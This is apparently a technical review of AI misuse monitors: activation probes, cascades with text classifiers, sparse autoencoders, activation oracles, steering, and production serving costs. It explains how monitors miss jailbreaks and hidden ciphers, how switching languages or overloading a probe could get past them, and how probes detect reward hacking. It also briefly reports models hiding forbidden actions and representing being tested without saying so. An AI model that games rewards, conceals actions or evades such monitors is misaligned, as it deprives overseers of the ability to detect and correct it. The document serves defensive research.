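Handing inputs from Gemini to the probe can reduce the error as well as save calls. Suppose the 1,000 inputs with the lowest probe scores include two attacks, and Gemini would catch one of them but wrongly flag three harmless inputs. If a false alarm counts ten times as much as a missed attack, the probe's loss for clearing all 1,000 is 2 and Gemini's is 31. The method first hands over the inputs that add the least error per saved call, and it finds the lowest error available for each number of Gemini calls.

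If a developer's budget falls between two of these settings, the system can choose between them at random for each input, in the proportion that matches the budget. The setting with the lowest error never needs this randomisation.

The study's overall error, a weighted average over all the test sets, was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A cascade of the probe and Flash could still beat Flash alone while sending Flash only about 2% of inputs. Pairing the probe with Pro also improved on Pro alone, but the pairing with Flash was better at every cost, even though the team excluded reasoning tokens from Pro's cost.

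These results support using probes and language models together, but they do not establish how large the benefit is. The error bars for most settings overlap. The team also compared the settings on the test data, so the best one may look slightly better than it would on new data. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes, but not that it has deployed the cascade.

Google's and Anthropic's designs each follow a suggestion in Cunningham and colleagues' 2025 study. Anthropic now includes the first stage's score in the final decision, while Google escalates only the uncertain exchanges. A confident false alarm from the probe is therefore final in Google's cascade, but the classifier can still outweigh it in Anthropic's.

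### Letting either detector block

The next table compares parallel blocking, in which either detector can stop an exchange, with a rule that stops an exchange only when both detectors flag it. It uses the same million exchanges as before, with invented results for a probe and a classifier that each flag 0.1% of harmless traffic.

| Flagged by | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
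| Both detectors | 140 | 100 |
| Probe only | 24 | 900 |
| Classifier only | 26 | 900 |
| Neither | 10 | 997,900 |

A system that blocks only when both detectors flag an exchange stops 140 attacks and wrongly refuses 100 harmless exchanges. One that blocks when either detector flags an exchange stops 190 attacks but wrongly refuses 1,900 harmless exchanges. To reduce wrongful refusals to 1,000, the developer would have to raise both thresholds and give up some of the extra detections. Running the detectors in parallel also saves no computing, since the classifier has to read everything.

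*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared blocking on either monitor's flag with requiring both to agree, using a simple grammatical task. One monitor was built from sparse autoencoder features and the other from a handwritten rule. Only the first raised false alarms, and requiring agreement removed them all without losing any detections. The paper concludes that blocking on either flag helps when the monitors miss different cases, and requiring agreement helps when they raise different false alarms. The handwritten rule closely fit the test sentences, so a real misuse detector is unlikely to do as well.

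Both rules throw away information by reducing each score to yes or no. An exchange that one detector scores extremely high and the other just below its threshold counts the same as one that barely passes a single threshold. A result from statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows how to use the full scores. For any limit on false alarms, the rule that catches the most harmful cases is to flag those with the highest likelihood ratio:

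likelihood ratio = P(these scores | harmful) / P(these scores | harmless)

In the table, 70% of harmful exchanges and 0.01% of harmless ones trigger both detectors, so the ratio for that group is about 7,000. The ratio is about 144 for exchanges that only the classifier flags and 133 for those that only the probe flags. A developer should block exchanges that both detectors flag before blocking either of the other groups. With complete scores instead of yes-or-no flags, the same calculation can rank every exchange separately.

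The lemma also helps explain why averaging logits works. If the detectors make independent errors, the likelihood ratio for both scores is the product of the two separate ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. A well-calibrated detector's logit equals the logarithm of its likelihood ratio plus a constant, so adding or averaging the logits gives the best possible ranking of exchanges. Real detectors are neither perfectly calibrated nor independent, and a simple average counts shared evidence twice.

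In *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, Hua and colleagues (2025) apply the lemma to systems with a limited budget. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Hua's framework finds the combination of monitors with the highest recall while trading off the cost of monitoring against the cost of intervening. If human reviewers examine flagged conversations, for example, money spent on running a better classifier is not available for reviewers, and the best system may escalate less so that people can examine more of what it flags. Anthropic's simpler design uses fixed weights and two thresholds, and Cunningham and colleagues relied on human attackers to test whether the result was good enough.

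### Where to set the final threshold

The developer has to choose a new threshold for the combined score rather than reuse one from either detector. If the probe and the classifier each give 0.1% of harmless exchanges a logit above 4, the average of the two logits will be above 4 for far fewer, because the detectors seldom both make such a large mistake on the same exchange. Keeping the threshold at 4 would therefore reduce false alarms but let through attacks that the system could have stopped. The developer should lower it until the false-positive rate of the whole system, including the gate, reaches the chosen limit.

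That limit depends on how the developer weighs different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but weighted false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks less than half as heavily as missed attacks. With these weights, the best threshold limits false alarms for everyday users first and allows more mistakes on legitimate security work. A company whose customers are mostly security professionals would probably choose different weights.

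Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's assistance, because harmless examples of each have different score distributions. They then moved both thresholds by the same amount until the monitor flagged the intended share of harmless sessions. They counted sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt a long piece of work. They did not compare this method with other ways of setting the two thresholds together.

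Coarse scores make it harder to meet a strict limit on false alarms. The text monitors in that study gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many sessions had the same score. At a limit of 1%, the text monitor Kimi K3 flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions and Iris flagged 38. Lowering Kimi K3's threshold by one point would have exceeded the limit, so part of its allowance went unused. A fine-tuned classifier that produces a logit avoids most of this problem.

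Anthropic's production system refuses 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the text-only cascade that preceded it. That is 140 more refusals per million exchanges, but the production system uses about an eighth as much computing. Anthropic emphasises that the 0.05% rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% of its first system. It is only about a third lower than the 0.073% of the company's later version of that first design.

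The probe may have caused some of the extra refusals, since it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers and has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. But the two cascades guarded different models, and their traffic may have differed too. The production system also withstood human attackers better, and some of that advantage could come from a stricter final threshold. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to set both cascades to the same refusal rate on the same traffic and have testers attack each one.

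## What sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools can add

Sparse autoencoders can work as live misuse detectors, but in most published tests plain probes have done as well or better with less effort. Tools that describe activations in words are too slow and unreliable to judge every exchange, so they are better suited to the few that a detector has flagged. Researchers can also use both kinds of tool offline to find out what a probe responds to and correct its training data. Steering and circuit breakers change activations instead of only reading them. They can make a model resist more jailbreaks, but they usually weaken its other abilities to some degree.

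### How features become a detector

A single number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation h as a much longer list of features z, then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

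The function f sets all but the strongest features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b until ĥ is close to h while only a few features are active. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so researchers interpret each one afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most, often using a language model to write the description.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained a sparse autoencoder at OpenAI on activations from GPT-4o. It has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active at a typical token. They took each feature's highest value in a conversation, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on them, here called a feature probe. With all the training data, ten features gave competitive results on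 harassment.

The table shows a hypothetical probe that uses three features. Its score is σ(0.8 · pathogens + 0.5 · instructions − 0.6 · gardening − 4).

| Question | Pathogens | Instructions | Gardening | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I grow anthrax at home? | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| How do I grow tomatoes at home? | 0 | 4 | 5 | −5.0 | 0.01 |
| Who developed the anthrax vaccine? | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

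The vaccine question gets a fairly high score, and the table shows that all of it comes from the pathogen feature. A plain probe could make the same mistake, but finding the cause would take more work because its weights apply to thousands of unlabeled numbers.

Taking the highest value makes sense for features because a feature is usually zero unless its concept is present. Raw activations rise and fall for many unrelated reasons, and taking the highest value of each made plain probes worse in Tillman and Mossing's tests.

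A full sparse autoencoder also needs far more computation than a plain probe. With 5,376 numbers per activation, as in Gemma 3 27B, and 131,072 features, the encoder needs about 1.4 billion operations per token, or 2.6% of what the model needs. A detector that uses only 1,000 features needs about 11 million, provided the software can compute each feature separately. Tillman and Mossing's training method kept only the 64 strongest features, which required comparing every feature, so for detection they applied a fixed threshold to each feature separately.

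### Tests against plain probes

Tillman and Mossing compared the methods on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. The harassment and violence data came from 2,610 passages labelled by experts. Feature probes beat plain probes on most tasks, but not on film reviews when training data were scarce.

They also tried a version of the suffix probe described earlier, which reads the activation after an added question. It needed the fewest training examples and generalised well, but combining it with feature probes brought no substantial further gain. Feature probes trained on English generalised poorly to other languages.

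A much larger comparison was less favourable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences, and used activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task they chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with feature probes added to the options. They picked a feature probe for 14 tasks the second time, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

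The team expected features to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried small training sets, rare positive examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar test data. Feature probes brought no consistent improvement under any of these conditions. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature separated the English examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the examples were translated into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase and not to the idea. Users could easily evade a misuse detector built on such a feature by switching languages.

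The result also depended on how well the plain probes could use a whole passage.

| Feature probe reads | Plain methods read | Tasks where the feature probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of these does better in validation | Last token, or an attention-weighted average of all tokens | 8.7% |

Feature probes did much better than plain methods when only the feature probes could read every token, but more than half of that advantage disappeared once the plain methods could too. Some of the advantage Tillman and Mossing found may also come from unequal access to tokens. They did not test an attention probe, the design that Google DeepMind later developed further for misuse detection.

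Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the test closest to misuse detection. They looked for harmful intent in requests wrapped in jailbreaks and held some jailbreaks out of training. They expected a probe on a few features to handle new jailbreaks better because it would avoid accidental patterns in the data. But plain probes were already nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, so features could add almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues' later results on stories and gradual attacks show that harder test sets exist, and feature probes might have more room to help there.

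One favourable result comes from a product. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built feature probes to find personal data in text for the Japanese company Rakuten, which deployed them. Feature probes handled the change from synthetic training data to real production data better than the alternatives did. The probes read a separate model, run for this purpose, and scored 96%, while the same model scored 51% when it gave its verdict in words. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, and according to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of podcast notes, its own staff have said that features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting harmful intent and personal data.

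Both large comparisons measured AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test has only 373 negative examples, far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A developer with plenty of varied training data has little reason to replace a plain probe. There is more reason to try feature probes when the available data are synthetic or poorly matched to real traffic, although the evidence comes mainly from Rakuten.

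### Asking an oracle about flagged cases

A probe tests for one property, which its training labels fix in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any written question about another model's activations. In the version Anthropic describes, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one activation from the studied model to the oracle's own vectors. The oracle then answers in ordinary sentences.

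Anthropic trained its oracles to answer questions about hidden instructions given to the model, to classify text from the model's activations, and to predict the words before or after the point where an activation was taken. The researchers then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. One such model gave hints about a word but never stated it, and the researchers asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tests like this.

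Activation oracles did much worse on ordinary models. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that 49.4% of answers were too vague to be useful, such as saying the model was unsure about its calculations. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA" when asked about a problem on arranging plates.

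The most revealing test used pairs of passages with identical words at the point where the oracle read the activations. One passage included all the facts the model needed, and the other left out an important one. The activations differed because the earlier text differed, but the oracle gave the same verdict on both passages in 53 of 54 pairs. It seemed to rely mostly on the nearby words, which it had been trained to reconstruct. A misuse reviewer already has those words, so an oracle is useful only if it can report something else.

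*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) gave oracles activations from several layers and trained them on questions that are hard to answer from nearby words alone. The new oracles were less vague than earlier ones and made things up less often, but the team calls the gains in capability marginal. After further training on specific tasks, the oracles still never outperformed simple linear probes, so a developer who knows what to look for should still train a probe.

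*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer also doesn't show how certain the oracle is. One remedy is to ask the same question several times. When Bauer and colleagues asked once per case in the secret-word test, 46.6% of the answers were right. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. For yes-or-no questions, the logits are more informative than the written answer. On one test of whether a model was flattering the user, an oracle's answers were no better than chance because it nearly always answered no, but its logits still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

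Repeated questions increase the computing an oracle needs. Suppose an oracle the size of Gemma 3 27B processes 100 tokens to answer one question, counting the placeholders, the question and the answer. That takes about 5.4 trillion operations, roughly 4,000 times as many as an all-layer linear probe needs for a whole exchange of 2,000 tokens. This is still only 5% of the computing that produced the exchange, but asking ten times at each of twenty points would take ten times as much computing as the exchange did.

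Running the oracle on every exchange would be far too expensive. Running it only on refusals, which make up 500 per million exchanges in Anthropic's production system, would add just 0.5% to the cost of serving all the traffic. The oracle's answers could help a reviewer decide where to look, but the error rates above are far too high for an oracle to overturn a refusal or ban a user.

Newer tools may produce more reliable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The second model can't rebuild the activation if the description leaves out important information, so training favours informative descriptions. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus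 4.6 and found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was sensible because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

The Jacobian lens needs much less computing. It uses one matrix per layer to translate an activation into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary, and they tested the lens on reasoning, not misuse.

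### Finding and correcting a detector's mistakes

Interpretability tools can improve a detector without running on live traffic. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature separated the two well, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. They found that the ChatGPT passages usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones often ended in a space. A classifier trained on these data could score well without learning anything about style.

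The same thing could easily happen in misuse data. If a language model writes the harmful examples and people write the harmless ones, a classifier could learn to treat a small difference in formatting as a sign of harm. A developer could compare the features that are most active in each class, remove any accidental differences from the data and retrain.

Sparse autoencoders are not essential for this. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it scored punctuation highest, which revealed the same problem. However, sparse autoencoder features already have descriptions for some open models, and they can separate causes that a single probe score combines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls finding accidental patterns and faulty data the best current case for using sparse autoencoders.

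Sparse autoencoder features can also help find mislabelled training data. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature did not match many of the labels. Many of the sentences it picked out turned out to be mislabelled, including some that were labelled grammatical but plainly were not. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels overall. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was right more often than probes trained on the faulty labels. A misuse team could use such mismatches to choose which training conversations an expert should reread.

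To explain a false alarm, researchers have to show that a feature caused it, not just that the feature was active at the time. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a related problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a sentence saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features for detecting harm and refusing, which together kept the model's attention away from the correct answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

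A text classifier is a language model too, so researchers could study its errors in the same way. If turning down a pathogen feature cleared hundreds of false alarms on medical questions, the developer would know to write more harmless training examples about pathogens. Retraining is safer than turning the feature down permanently, because the classifier may also need it to detect real attacks.

### Goodfire's route from a signal to a probe

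Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) shows how a discovery about a model's activations can become a live monitor for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets credit for a task without doing it properly, for example by copying the answers or exploiting a fault in the grading, so the monitor looks for misconduct by the model rather than by a user.

The team, led by Leon Bergen, Usha Bhalla and colleagues, started with simple synthetic examples of computer code. They averaged the activations over each of two groups of examples and subtracted one average from the other:

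v = mean(h, cheating) − mean(h, honest)

The product v · h then measures how far any new activation points in the cheating direction. This method needs very few examples and no training, but the direction could reflect something accidental, such as the length of the code. To check, the team searched ordinary internet text for the passages with the highest scores. One described manufacturers that design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in real use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither looks like the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something close to gaming a measure.

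The researchers then trained probes to detect the signal in agents' work. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when they read the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The probes can also run during a task, so a developer could stop an agent partway through or repair a task that encourages cheating.

A misuse team could follow the same steps with paired requests, such as how to attack a network and how to defend it. Reading the highest-scoring texts before training would show whether the signal reflected harmful intent or only the topic of hacking.

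The results would not carry over easily to user misuse, which is much rarer than reward hacking. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks. When at least half of runs contain the behaviour, most alarms from a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate are correct. With user misuse, the same rate would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

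### Steering and circuit breakers

A developer can also use what interpretability research finds to change the model's behaviour directly. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + α · v

The vector v points towards the desired behaviour and α sets its strength. The vector applies to every exchange, so there is no need to detect whether an exchange is harmful. The main drawback is that it applies equally to harmless requests.

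Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, used features to choose a more precise vector. They took harmful requests that a model would normally refuse, wrapped each one in a jailbreak, and compared the features at the words of the request with and without the wrapper. The differences show how the jailbreak changes the model's representation of the request. Their method selects the features that change most consistently and pushes them back towards their values in the plain request.

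Suppose Δ contains the average changes and m is a list of ones and zeros that picks out the selected features. Adding α(m ⊙ Δ) to the features and rebuilding the activation gives

h′ = h + α · W_dec · (m ⊙ Δ)

The last term does not depend on h, so the developer can compute it once. The live system then adds this fixed vector without running the autoencoder. All the interpretability work happens beforehand, when the developer decides what the vector should contain.

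The team tested this on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and thirteen kinds of jailbreak, some of them held out of training. Feature-based steering gave a better balance of safety and ability than ordinary steering on all four models. But as it made the models resist more jailbreaks, they followed ordinary instructions less well, though their general knowledge hardly suffered. So sparse autoencoders, which rarely improve on plain probes as detectors, may be more useful for choosing how to intervene. The evidence for that is limited, because the test covered only four small models and only one of the jailbreaks adapted to the defence.

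Circuit breakers fine-tune the model in advance so that its representations of harmful content point in an unrelated direction and it can no longer continue a harmful answer coherently. In Assogba and colleagues' comparison, this method generally did worst because fluency fell almost to zero on three of the four models.

The fluency score came from replies to harmful requests. Circuit breakers are designed to disrupt those replies, so the score does not show that the models became incoherent for ordinary users. Incoherent output is worse than a clear refusal, but the combined score counts it as lost ability. Latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model against disturbances to its own activations, reached the highest safety on three models, but the developer cannot adjust its strength afterwards, as they can with steering.

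A developer could reduce the side effects of steering by turning it on only when a probe's score is moderately high. Most users would then get the unmodified model. But steering would not help against attacks that the probe misses, which are the ones where another layer of defense would be most valuable.

### Whether probes count as interpretability

Some researchers see deployed probes as ordinary classifiers. Like a spam filter, a probe is trained on labeled examples and outputs a score without explaining it. Its inputs are a model's internal activations, but people can use the probe without understanding them.

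*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives this view some support. It found that probes for harmful requests rely only partly on information beyond the words of the prompt. The probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe trained on a base model also kept its accuracy on two later versions, even though the direction representing safety had turned by up to 35 degrees. Although this signal is stable, it may still largely reflect vocabulary.

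The opposing argument is that probes rely on a discovery about models, which is that many concepts correspond to directions in the activations. Probes also find things that monitors reading the text miss. Goodfire's probes caught cheating that language models missed when they read the agents' written reasoning, and the cipher probe described earlier detected harmful messages hidden in poems far more often than Claude Sonnet did.

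These positions are partly compatible, because a probe can detect something hidden without explaining it. If a developer wants to block harmful exchanges similar to those in its tests, an accurate probe is enough. Predicting how the probe will handle a new kind of attack is harder, and it helps to know whether the probe responds to intent, subject or wording. To find out, someone has to inspect the texts that score highly, or change the activations and observe the effect.

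Researchers also disagree about what the poor results for sparse autoencoders mean. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the Google DeepMind team that even a perfect set of features might not make better probes. He argued that the tests measure whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether sparse autoencoders describe a model correctly. This is a fair objection to using the tests to judge sparse autoencoders in general, but a developer choosing a misuse detector needs the narrower result about classifiers.

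In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems where it can measure progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging probes, features and oracles only by whether some chosen metric improves. This is a problem in misuse detection, where a probe that has learned to recognise punctuation can get an excellent score.

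Others think sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary for understanding a model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in a 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most individual neurons are understandable and that researchers misread early evidence as showing that models tangle unrelated concepts together. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models respond to few things and that short descriptions can predict when they will be active. If this holds up, developers could trace a probe's mistakes to the model's own neurons without training a sparse autoencoder.

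### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team did much of the best-known work on breaking models into understandable features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its main subjects are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

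One of Lindsey's reasons is the team's concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes monitors that read activations more urgent, and Lindsey wants the team to evaluate and deploy them as well as improve them.

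Another reason is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators then need to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. They may also have many transcripts to search. According to Goodfire, Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million. A probe could pick out the transcripts worth studying, and researchers could use slower tools on those.

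## Running the monitors in production and acting on alerts

A probe adds almost no computation to a model, but it still slows a live service because the server has to extract activations from a highly optimised program and hold back each token until the probe has scored it. On Reflection AI's model Beam, this lowered total output by less than 8%. Maintenance may be the greater burden, because each new model needs a new probe, and only someone with access to the model's activations can run one. The developer also has to decide what an alert should trigger, which depends on how early alerts arrive and how often they are wrong.

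### Getting activations out of the inference engine

Developers serve large models with an inference engine, a program that packs requests from many users onto a group of GPUs. SGLang and vLLM are leading open-source engines. Their optimisations make activations hard to collect, as Goodfire found when it modified SGLang to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the main obstacles to collecting activations. The inference engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the software has to track which activation belongs to which conversation. In a live monitor, a mistake could raise an alert on the wrong user. The engine also splits long prompts into pieces and processes them separately, so one conversation's activations arrive in several batches. Kimi K2 runs across eight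 GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights, and at some points in a layer no GPU has the complete activation. Goodfire collected activations just after the engine had combined the slices, so it didn't need to assemble them itself.

Moving activations off the GPU can also delay the model. Goodfire's software quickly copies them to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, then a separate process moves them out while the model keeps running. One eight-GPU server could record 14,000 tokens a second, and ten servers could cover three billion tokens in about six hours. A simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware.

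Goodfire recorded activations to train a sparse autoencoder, so it could collect them while the model processed existing text rather than while it generated new text. It chose not to support CUDA graphs, which are prerecorded sequences of GPU operations. Inference engines use them to speed up generation, but they are hard to interrupt with extra steps. A live monitor has to score replies as the model generates them, so turning CUDA graphs off would slow every user's reply. Alfano and colleagues kept CUDA graphs on while Beam generated text, and ran their Iris probe either on one of Beam's GPUs or on an extra one.

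### Holding tokens and keeping state

A score can prevent harm only if it arrives before the text reaches the user or the agent's command runs. In Alfano and colleagues' tests, the receiving software released each token only after its score arrived, and waited for the last scores before it accepted another request. A developer could shorten the delay by releasing text immediately and holding only an agent's commands, but users would see the start of a harmful answer before the system cut it off.

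The server also has to store Iris's memory of each session, which is only about half a kilobyte however long the session lasts. A probe that uses ordinary attention over all earlier tokens has to store data for each one. The version that Alfano and colleagues tested stores 512 numbers per token, or about a gigabyte for a session of a million tokens. It caught 75% of harmful chunks, averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%, compared with 78% for Iris, so the extra storage did not improve detection.

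The probe's memory has to match the engine's state. When a user sends another message in a long conversation, the engine usually reuses its stored work on the earlier text. The model then computes no new activations for that text, so the probe needs a saved copy of its own memory from the same point. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps only those it accepts. The probe has to discard the effect of the rejected tokens, or its memory will include text that nobody received. Alfano and colleagues used both techniques in their tests, with eight draft tokens at a time and 64 gigabytes reserved for saved copies of the probe's memory.

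Sometimes a score doesn't arrive. Releasing the text anyway lets an attacker who can overload the probe switch off the defence, but holding it means that a fault in a very small classifier can stop the whole service. Alfano and colleagues released only text with valid scores and set the maximum wait at 30 seconds. Every scored request that finished had valid scores, but the tests lasted twenty minutes each, so they provide little evidence about rare faults.

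### What monitoring cost on Beam

Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four Nvidia B300 GPUs and simulated 1 to 64 simultaneous users working on agent tasks. The table shows the results for 64 users.

| Result | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on an extra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of output throughput | None | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Loss of throughput per GPU | None | 4.8% | About 20% |
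| Median time to complete a reply | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

Throughput is the number of tokens the server produces each second across all users. On the shared GPU, the throughput loss stayed below 8% at every user count. With the extra GPU, the loss was 0.6%, which may not be a real loss because control runs without a probe differed by up to 1.4%.

Users would notice the delay more than these figures suggest. Replies took 18% longer with the shared GPU and 11% longer with the extra one. The median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds on the shared GPU. Throughput fell much less because the server can work on other requests while one user's tokens wait for their scores.

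The extra GPU is expensive for such a small classifier. The expense could make more sense if one scoring GPU served several copies of the model, but in the tests each monitored copy had its own.

Operation counts are a poor guide to how much a probe will reduce throughput in production. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) described linear probes as having "virtually no additional computational cost", which is true of Iris's arithmetic. Iris needs about 690,000 operations per token and Beam about 46 billion, so the probe adds 0.0015%. The measured loss of throughput on the shared GPU was roughly 3,000 times that percentage, so nearly all of it came from scheduling, moving data and waiting.

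A second language model would still need far more computation. Iris can score all of the roughly 41,000 tokens in the average test session with about 28 billion operations, while Kimi K3, one of the text monitors in the study, needs about 208 billion operations to read a single token.

*Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3* (Lubana, Watts and colleagues, October 2026) describes cyber probes that Goodfire built for Kimi K3 itself. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire has not openly released the software that connects its probes to an inference engine, while instructions for adding Iris to SGLang and vLLM are available. Outsiders can therefore repeat Iris's serving tests more easily than Goodfire's. Goodfire has a commercial interest in such monitors.

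### Retraining for each new model

A probe's weights apply to one model's activations. Another model's activation vectors may have a different length, and even if they don't, the same position will usually represent something different. A text classifier can start monitoring a new model immediately, although the developer should check its threshold.

The developer can reuse the labeled training conversations by running them through the new model, collecting fresh activations and training a new probe on those. Alfano and colleagues' training set has 2.1 billion tokens. One eight-GPU server could process it in about 42 hours at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking. The speed would vary between models, but a large developer could easily spare that much computing.

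Choosing and testing the new probe takes further work. Alfano and colleagues considered 648 combinations of probe design, layer and training settings before their main comparison. A team that kept the same design would have fewer combinations to try but would still need to find the best layer.

Conversations from an older model may also be a slightly poorer match for the new one. When the team trained the Iris design on conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1 and tested it on Beam's, it caught about 80% of harmful chunks, averaged over false-positive rates up to 10%. Training on Beam's own conversations raised this to 86%. The probe could therefore be weakest when a model launches, before the developer has collected much of its real traffic. Automated attacks can supply some examples before launch. For half of 100 objectives, the team's attacking agent got Beam to do something harmful within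 30 queries.

Small updates to a model may not require a new probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, discussed earlier, found that a probe stayed accurate on two later versions of the model it was trained on. A developer should still retest the probe after each update, because a probe that no longer works may stop raising alerts, and the developer could mistake that for an absence of misuse.

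Thresholds also need regular review, even if the model stays the same. At the 5% setting, the share of harmless sessions that Iris flagged varied widely by source.

| Source of harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-chat, ordinary coding | 0.6% |
| Automated red-teaming | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost nine percentage points, but the differences are still too large to ignore. A threshold that suits software developers could make the product very frustrating for security professionals. The safest way to set the threshold is to run the probe on live traffic without acting on its alerts, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. Kramár and colleagues warn that probes are fragile when inputs change, so the developer should repeat this trial run when customers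 start using the model in new ways.

A new architecture can also disrupt the connection between the probe and the engine. Kimi K3 mixes two kinds of attention layer, 69 of one and 24 of the other. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that this design conflicts with most of a serving system's usual assumptions. For instance, the model overwrites part of its memory as it reads, so the engine cannot return to an earlier point unless it saved a copy of the memory there. Engineers may have to rebuild a probe's integration with the engine as well as retrain its weights.

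Changing the misuse policy is another reason to retrain. Iris enforces one fixed cyber policy, so new rules would require new labels and a new probe, whereas a prompted text monitor needs only a new prompt. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect, but call this an open research problem.

### Who can run a probe

A company that buys access to a closed model receives text but not activations, so it can run its own text classifier on requests and replies but has to rely on the provider for any probe. It usually cannot change the probe's policy or threshold, which is inconvenient for a hospital or security firm whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

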